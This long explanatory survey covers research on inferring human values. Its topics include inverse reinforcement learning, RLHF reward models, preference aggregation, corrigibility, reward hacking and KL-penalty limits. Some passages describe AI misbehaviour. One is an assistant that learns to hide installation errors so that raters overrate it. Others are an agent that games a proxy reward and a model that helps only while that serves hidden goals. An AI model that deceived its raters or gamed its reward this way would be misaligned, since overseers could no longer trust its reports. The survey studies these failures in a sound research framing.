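Learning the biases beat both standard assumptions, but only with the extra premise. The last row is close to what one would expect from the theorem. In a second test, the researchers moved the walls and used each method to predict the agent's next actions. For an agent that planned perfectly, the method without the start had recovered almost nothing of what the agent wanted, yet it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the method with the start.

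The experiment also shows a practical drawback of using a neural network as the planner, which is that it plans imprecisely. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behavior, the score rose from about 87% to 98.1% for perfectly rational agents, and it was above 96% even for agents prone to temptation. But the exact planner scored only 8.7% on agents that were rational apart from random noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that a middle course that combines learning with what is known about human biases is more promising for now. All of their agents were simulated, with biases much more regular than a person's.

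### When the model of rationality is slightly wrong

Any usable assumption about human rationality will be somewhat inaccurate. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that accounts only for a bias toward short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

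That model is badly wrong, and Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. If the observer has the agent's discount rate wrong by any amount, then in any environment where actions make a difference, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how the environment works.

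Potential shaping causes the trouble because the rewards it adds cancel only at the right discount factor. Suppose a traveler who goes from A to C through B, instead of directly, gains an extra 0.9x on the first step and loses x on the second. These changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, so an observer who assumes that factor cannot tell whether they are present. If the true factor is 0.91, they add up to −0.01x, which is −10 when x = 1,000. However small the error in the discount factor, a large enough x can reverse the choice of route.

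A mistake about the environment can do the same damage. Someone who steps right on a slippery floor is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. The two are equivalent on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, they make opposite directions optimal.

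These are again worst cases. A single bad pair of reward functions defeats the guarantee, but no traveller plausibly has a reward that adds 1,000 units on one step and subtracts them on the next. Skalse and Abate note that an observer could exclude such pairs by considering only certain reward functions, such as simple ones, provided that the true one is among them, but this would be another normative assumption. They also found that if the agent is rational with noise, the observer can be wrong about the amount of noise and still recover the right ranking of policies. That doesn't contradict the collapse to 8.7% in the grid experiment, where the planner was built for agents with hardly any noise.

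If the observer knows exactly what the bias is, it can even help them infer preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one is larger.

### Looking inside the head

The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where evidence about how the brain produces that behavior might also help. Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but he is betting very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and believe that she will win, because only one pair of cards would beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe from his confidence that he holds that pair.

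Suppose we could read the procedure she follows. One possible procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both produce the same action here, but it seems clear that she wants the money only if she follows the first.

It seems clear because the steps have labels such as "chance of winning", which a brain lacks. A neuroscientist who finds a signal that rises before the smoker lights up must still decide whether it represents a want, a habit or a forecast. For the reasons already given, recording more of the smoker's behavior will not settle this. So brain evidence can rule out explanations that behavior leaves open, but interpreting it requires an assumption about which processes count as wanting. That assumption may be easier to defend than one about the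 smoker's values, since it could be the same for everyone.

### Language models as a source of shared assumptions

Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of judgments people make about each other, such as "he wants to quit but can't help himself", which separate a person's reward from the planner. A language model trained on such text could learn the assumptions people share without anyone having to list them.

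*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) makes a version of this case using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Barnett disputes the older claim that it would be hard to specify a function that says how good any outcome is by human standards. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett argues that developers could ask such a model whether an outcome is good, and expected the answers to be about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Anyone can also read these answers, whereas a system that only understood human values might not reveal that understanding.

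This does not refute the theorem, because what people write is also behavior, and a perverse enough planner could explain all of it. A developer who uses a model's answers as a guide to human values assumes that people mostly mean what they write about their values. But that is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of human bias, and few people would reject it. The reply also draws on the weak point about languages, because "what this person wants" may be a short description for a system that has already learned human concepts. The inference problem then looks far less hopeless in practice than the half-maximal regret bound suggests.

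How much was solved depends partly on what "human values" means. If it means the answers people give when asked, GPT-4 came close. If it means what people would want after learning and reflecting much more, a model's small errors about how people reflect could grow into large errors about what they would end up wanting.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a different objection, which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in a reply to Barnett's post. He wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. On this view, the hard part is making a system pursue those outcomes, and giving it an accurate model of human values does not achieve that. Another reply was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the alignment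 problem. Defenders of Barnett answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about whether a system can find out what people want, whereas the objection from Yudkowsky and MIRI is about whether it will act on what it finds. Even if Barnett is entirely right about the first question, the second remains open, and he says explicitly in his post that GPT-4 may not care about human values.

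In a later comment in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also addresses the second step. GPT-4 might only predict human morality while wanting something else, but Barnett finds it more plausible that its good behavior is what it seems and will generalize, as many other learned properties do. The theorem also applies here, with the AI system as the observed agent. Good behavior fits both a model that wants to help and one that wants something else but has found that helping serves its goals for now. Preferring the first explanation because it is simpler relies on a method that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be insufficient for people. Barnett's appeal to how learned properties usually generalize is the stronger half of the argument because it brings in evidence about training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a cautious approach to the same problem and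 examines which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, given what an observer cannot know about the system's model of the world.

One participant in the discussion proposed a test that doesn't require settling what the model "really" wants. This commenter wrote that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the question is whether they will keep doing so under pressure. If no user could trick the models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters on inputs or outputs, that would be evidence that they will. Another commenter stressed that developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. But developers still have to work out which of those numbers represent a goal and which represent a belief about what people want to hear, just as an observer of Alice would have to work out what each step of her procedure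 represents.

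## What human feedback leaves undetermined

Instead of inferring what people want from how they act, developers can ask them to compare a model's answers, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual link between people's choices and the reward model's scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person picks answer a over answer b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

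where u is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

If people follow this formula, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b equals u(a) − u(b). Unlimited comparisons then determine every difference between scores, and the only unknown left is a constant added to every score. This is why, in Skalse and colleagues' analysis, noisy comparisons were enough to find the best policy.

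The Bradley-Terry model is a normative assumption because it specifies how people's choices relate to what they value. It assumes that a single set of scores underlies all the choices, and the standard method also assumes that raters see everything that matters, but neither assumption is true of the people who rate chatbots.

### Pooling people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Pooling their comparisons gives these win rates:

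| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training always ranks options by their total win rate if every pair is equally common in the data and the reward model can give each option any score. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. It follows from the condition for the best fit, which (leaving out a small penalty on large scores) is

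Σ P(a over c) = Σ p(a, c)

for each option a, where the sums run over its rivals c, P is the model's prediction and p is the actual win rate. The predicted total rises with a's score, so an option with more wins needs a higher score. Here the best fit is about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. It predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

B isn't an absurd choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer may not know that training has produced this compromise. The compromise also depends on which other answers are in the data, and without C, A would win.

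The rule also gives raters who know how the training works a reason to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A ranks first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of answers by average utility from people's comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons. They describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 9.2 points. If the minority gains only 2 points, the average effect is a loss of 0.4 points. In both cases, 80% of the comparisons favor the answer without the information, so an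 algorithm can't tell the two cases apart.

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, each person always picks the option they like better, so their choices don't show how strong the preference is. Bradley-Terry training still ranks options by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The grant is different because the variation is much larger for one answer than for the other. Even so, average utility isn't obviously the right target. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count tends to give extremes less weight.

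Other recent work examines what happens when choices depart from the Bradley-Terry formula for any reason. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups. The first group is ahead by a measure based on the log-odds of raters' choices, but the fitted reward model gives the second group the higher average score. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a departure also slows learning, because developers who pick pairs at random need a number of comparisons that grows roughly as n² instead of n log n for n options. For 1,000 options, that means about a million comparisons instead of 7,000, leaving other factors aside.

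Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution signals that raters disagree or judged by different standards. The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons favor the more helpful answer and half favor the more harmless one. The model's training data didn't label which was which. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

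| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, using its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, using its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. A harmful but helpful answer has a wide range of scores, so its low end is poor. This caution is useful against jailbreaks, but it could make the admissions chatbot worse, because raters also disagree about the grant information. The method can reveal a disagreement, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

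### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a single rater with stable preferences can mislead a reward model if the rater can't see some of the relevant events. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows no error, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training on the rater's choices teaches the assistant to suppress errors.

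In the formal model, the rater sees observations o and has a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s produced them. The rater compares expected rewards under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the answers as judgments of what really happened, so it learns how good each sequence looks instead of how good it is. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, the first must differ from the second in at least one of two ways:

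- Deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates its results by more, and it looks better.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates its results by less, but it achieves less.

In overjustification, for example, an assistant fills the log with details the rater doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would take a short log as a sign that the assistant had skipped the work.

The theorem assumes that each sequence of events always produces the same observations. It applies even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy the assistant was following and reasoned perfectly, but then the rater would hardly need to look at the log.

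One remedy is to model what raters believe and correct for it. Lang and colleagues show how much ambiguity would remain if developers knew those beliefs perfectly. Suppose G gives the true total reward of each sequence. Another function fits all the comparisons if and only if it equals G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ is a change that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation.

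The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees such a log believes there is a 90% chance that the assistant left errors visible. The rater's comparisons then reveal only the sum of 0.9 times the value of visible errors and 0.1 times the value of suppressed errors. If that sum is 10, the two values could be 10 and 10, or they could be 0 and 100. An assistant trained on the second pair would suppress errors whenever it could. More comparisons of the same logs cannot rule out the second pair, but showing the rater which command the assistant used would.

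In other tasks, such as the example with the overlong log, no ambiguity remains because the rater's beliefs and choices together determine the total rewards. Lang and colleagues also prove that, in such cases, a small enough error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. That is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result about discount factors, where any error removed the guarantee.

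Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater in four versions of the two installation tasks. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck because, according to their theory, the data did not determine the right answer. Real raters are harder to model because they differ from one another and don't form beliefs about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only people's expectations about the features they care about, or mixing many cheap ratings with a few from people who saw everything. A rater could also question the AI system about what it did, but this would require a way to get honest answers.

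### Arrow's theorem and ethical cycles

Even if every rater sees everything and reports honestly, someone must still combine their rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions: it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and does not always follow one person. The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why removing C changed the order of A and B.

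*Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* (aashishreddy) reports that Abhilash Mishra used Arrow's theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to argue in 2023 that RLHF cannot achieve universal alignment. But Arrow's theorem constrains AI systems less than it constrains elections. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) points out that the theorem depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, such as the assumption that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. A system with evidence of how much the grant matters to each student would have more information than rankings provide, but pooled comparisons do not supply that evidence.

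Eckersley thinks that theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, pose a more serious problem. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that many people find plausible. With illustrative numbers for well-being, they are:

1. A million people at level 100 are at least as good as any population at level 3, however large.
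2. Raising the million to 101 and adding a huge number of people at level 1 doesn't make things worse.
3. If enough people were added, putting everyone at level 2 is at least as good as that unequal population.
4. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 makes things better.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the large population at level 3 is better than the original million, which contradicts step 1. Eckersley argues that learning from feedback doesn't avoid this contradiction, because people who compare these outcomes two at a time may endorse every step. If a reward model gives each outcome one number, those numbers must contradict at least one step.

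Eckersley proposes letting the system treat some pairs as incomparable. At least two of the comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. The drawback is that the system needs another rule for when it cannot rank its options, such as asking a person or doing nothing. Few chatbot ratings compare whole populations, but Eckersley notes that a system that helps hospitals allocate money or doctors' time makes trade-offs between length of life, quality of life and fertility, whether or not anyone has written them down.

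### Overruling a unanimous preference

Arrow's theorem leaves open the possibility that standard reward learning at least respects unanimous preferences. The Borda count does so, but that result assumes that each option can have any score. Real reward models score an answer from its features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. It proves that with Bradley-Terry training, or any of a broad class of similar methods, such a model can rank a below b even though everyone prefers a.

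The proof starts with three answers described by two features: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority values both features equally and ranks the answers a, b, c. A minority dislikes the first feature, ignores the second, and ranks them in reverse. The two groups disagree about every pair, and the Bradley-Terry fit spaces the three scores evenly in the majority's order. This requires a positive weight on the first feature and zero weight on the second.

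We can now add a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of c at, say, (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers this copy to c because its features add up to 0.01, and the minority prefers it because its first feature is lower. But the fitted model's score depends almost entirely on the first feature, so the copy scores below c. If the copies are close enough to the originals, adding them barely changes the fit.

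*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on score differences. When raters disagree, large score differences increase the loss whichever option they favor, so the model fits mainly the comparisons that are common or involve big differences in features. A comparison between options with nearly identical features has little influence, even when every rater agrees on it.

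Many raters are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy apply the failure to a case where it still matters. Some developers train models on a written list of principles, and each principle can be treated as a voter. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this remains possible with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and a simple type of neural network of any fixed width of at least two units, within suitable limits on its weights.

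These theorems rule out a guarantee for one class of training methods, but not for all. Ge and colleagues give a method for linear models that never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. Among the answers that some choice of weights can rank first, it puts first the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills the remaining places in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than linear Bradley-Terry training. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard training but change the data. If the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, a linear model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it may still go against a consistent majority.

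### Fair procedures instead of one true reward

A ranking cannot always agree with every majority preference. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, in which case no ranking agrees with all three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the number of raters grows. The finding depends on how varied the raters' preferences are, since raters who all agreed would never produce a cycle.

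Researchers have responded by questioning whether there is one true reward to find. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a position paper in which Conitzer and colleagues argue that disagreement is irreducible and that the task is to choose a principled way of combining feedback. Unidentifiability then matters less, because the developer has to justify a procedure rather than recover a hidden quantity.

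One such procedure, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote, and it may mix several answers at random when majorities form a cycle. In the example with three answers, it picks A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. The analysis assumes that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, where β measures how sharply choices track utilities. The worst-case ratio for Nash learning is about β/2, and no method can guarantee a lower one. For RLHF it is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit, once developers restrict how far training may move the model from its starting point. So even though comparisons cannot identify average utility, some methods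 lose far less of it than others in the worst case.

Random dictatorship is a simpler rule that picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule under which nobody gains by lying. Random dictatorship would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also aims to reflect groups in proportion to their size. But proportional influence is a poor fit for questions such as whether to help someone build a weapon, where most people would want the same answer every time. So choosing a procedure brings back some of the value judgments that the procedure was supposed to avoid.

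### The cost of agreeing on many values

People could also talk until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication that takes. N agents, some human and some artificial, have different information about M objectives, each of which gives every state of the world a value between 0 and 1. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of

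M N² log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This follows from the formula only if the number of values is astronomical. For 10 objectives, 5 agents and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 1,700 bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is about two sentences of text. A million objectives would need about 20 megabytes. The amount of information becomes prohibitive if every possible state of the world needs its own objective, because a world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. The proof doesn't establish whether human values are that fragmented, which is an empirical question.

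A stronger bound, which may matter more in practice, applies to a natural class of methods in which agents with different starting beliefs first work out a common set. With these methods, the work needed to reach agreement also grows in proportion to the number of states. For agents with limited computing power who learn about the world by sampling it, that work can grow exponentially with the number of states when rare events matter. Both bounds concern worst cases, and they don't rule out easier agreement between agents who need to agree only about a small part of the world.

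Nayebi advises agreeing on few values and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a post about the work, gives the example of a coding assistant, which has to write complete, working and well-documented code but doesn't have to solve morality. For more general systems, the post proposes corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi breaks this into five objectives, ranked so that no gain on a later one can justify a loss on an earlier one: defer to humans, preserve the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large side effects, and do the task.

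A commenter objected that an agent with strictly ordered goals would in practice consider only the first, since in an uncertain world almost every action slightly changes the chance of achieving it. Nayebi replied that the first four goals are tests of the current step and do not depend on long-range predictions. Waiting for approval, for example, always satisfies the first. The commenter accepted that the formal scheme works, but doubted that anyone could train a real system to treat those goals so shortsightedly.

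## How an imperfect reward fails under optimization

A developer who picks the wrong reward function may never notice. Both of the walker's reward functions give good directions as long as the paths don't change. Harm occurs when a system earns more of the proxy reward by moving into situations where the proxy and the intended reward disagree. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a standard example, an AI player in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

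### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are completely safe from this. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one:

V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_true(π) > V_true(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's preference between any two of the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean, although it scores some sets equally when the owner prefers one.

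That safety disappears if the robot can choose its actions at random. One policy might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores the first policy higher (1 versus 0.9), but the owner gets more from the second (1.9 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if the available policies include all the random ones, a proxy is unhackable in any such environment only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. In the proof, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a single direction of steepest improvement. If two reward functions have different directions, some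 small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because such a change is still possible within that set.

A finite list of policies may not have that room. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the policies on the list don't all behave alike, every reward function has a useful, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it. If the true reward is gradually altered until it reverses the order of two policies, it must first pass through a tie. At that point, the altered reward has lost a distinction without reversing any. But finding a safe proxy takes some knowledge of the true reward. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it isn't, because equal rewards would lead the robot to choose cleaning the other two rooms, worth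 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

Großmann cites the theorem to argue that training cannot guarantee alignment. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but "hackable" is a weak criticism of a proxy, because a single pair of policies is enough to meet the definition, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find that pair. The robot's attic-and-bedroom proxy is hackable once the robot can act at random, yet maximizing that proxy still gives the owner at least 2 of a possible 3. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict, and suggest measuring how likely optimization is to encounter a harmful change.

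### Leaving something out

The owner's kitchen gets no worse while the robot cleans elsewhere. In many tasks, though, the things the proxy omits compete for resources with the things it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

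Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, no level can fall below zero, and the system raises revenue and engagement together:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well for the first half of the process, which could lead the designers to trust it.

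Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute will eventually push true utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that people always want more of every attribute, that more of any attribute uses up resources, and that the system keeps optimizing as far as it can. It also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage, so the alarming version of the result applies to omitted attributes that can get very much worse.

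Either of two changes to the model removes the problem. The first is to prevent the system from affecting the omitted attributes. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect things they may not have thought of. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it includes the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the website example, revenue and engagement qualify at the start. At the midpoint all four attributes matter equally, and the designers should stop. Revising the proxy works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system might waste resources, the choice with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

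### Why low training error does not bound regret

A learned reward can also fail by being wrong about a few rare cases. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one worthless kind, which it overrates by 100 points. If 1 in 10,000 training answers is of that kind, the average training error is 0.01. But if good answers are worth at most 10, a policy that maximizes the score will give the worthless kind every time, so its regret is 10. Making that kind rarer in the data reduces the training error but leaves the regret at 10.

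Regret can be bounded if the training data cover every possible answer. If each answer has probability at least p in the data and the average error is δ, no single answer's error exceeds δ/p, so regret is at most 2δ/p. When p is 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.00005. A chatbot can give so many different answers that p is practically zero.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a more general bound, where a "coverage coefficient" amplifies the training error. This coefficient grows as a policy moves toward answers that were rare in the reward model's data, so optimization can weaken the guarantee that seemed to justify optimizing.

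More data of the same kind may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that isn't flexible enough to match people's judgments everywhere. The version that best fits the original policy's answers may fit the trained policy's answers badly. Even with unlimited data and training, RLHF may then fail to find the best policy.

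In tasks with many steps, a proxy reward can fail even if its error is small in every state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward, M, for reaching its goal but must then wait a very long time before it can try again. The proxy also gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends at a stepping stone on the way, where it can stay indefinitely. If each visit to the goal takes 1,000 steps, going there yields only about M/1,000 per step, so an agent that maximizes the average proxy reward never leaves the stepping stone.

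### When a penalty for change fails

Developers usually try to keep the trained policy close to the base policy it started from, where the reward model is more reliable. They subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution P has moved from a distribution Q:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether penalizing KL divergence from the base policy protects against errors in the reward. They modeled the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and found that the protection depends on how often the base policy produces very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

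The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the base policy except that a fraction 10/t of its answers have errors above t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare those answers originally were:

| Threshold t | Share of such answers | KL if the original chance was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
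|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

For comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the KL divergence that results from generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. It is 0.19 for the best of two answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. With a heavy tail, a policy can therefore gain 10 points of proxy reward while hardly departing from the base policy. The same construction works for a gain of any size. If true value is light-tailed, the new policy's true value stays close to the base policy's, because nearly all its answers are unchanged.

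If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. But Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice. If the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre answers, the highest scores go mostly to overrated mediocre answers.

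Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. A developer can also rule out a heavy tail by capping the reward. That is reasonable for chatbot answers but risky for a trading system, because a large loss and a ruinous one would then receive the same reward.

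### Optimizing less

The KL penalty limits an average, so it allows a few answers to become vastly more likely. In the table's first row, the heavy-tailed errors became ten million times more common. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), limits how much more likely each answer can become. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping those actions' relative probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected value of any nonnegative cost function is therefore at most 1/q times its expected value under the base policy, however inaccurate the proxy is.

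Suppose a base policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and that answer has a value of −10,000. Its other answers have values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The proxy scores those correctly but gives the harmful answer the top score.

| q | Average value of other answers | Chance of harm | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 50 | 0.01% | 49 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% | 85 |
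| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% | −1.5 |
| 0.001 | almost 100 | 10% | −910 |
| 0.0001 (maximizer) | – | 100% | −10,000 |

The expected cost equals the 1/q bound in every row. The best setting is about q = 0.14, but finding it requires knowing how common and how bad the harmful answers are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this objection and asks where a trusted base policy would come from. It also warns that increasing optimization will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the ordinary answers but eliminates the whole benefit.

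The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If an agent quantilizes ten choices separately with q = 0.1, a harmful combination of ten actions can become ten billion times more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the agent instead quantilizes only once, when choosing its final state. It explores every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If false rewards affect only a small fraction of states, the agent's average regret is close to zero.

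### What experiments have found

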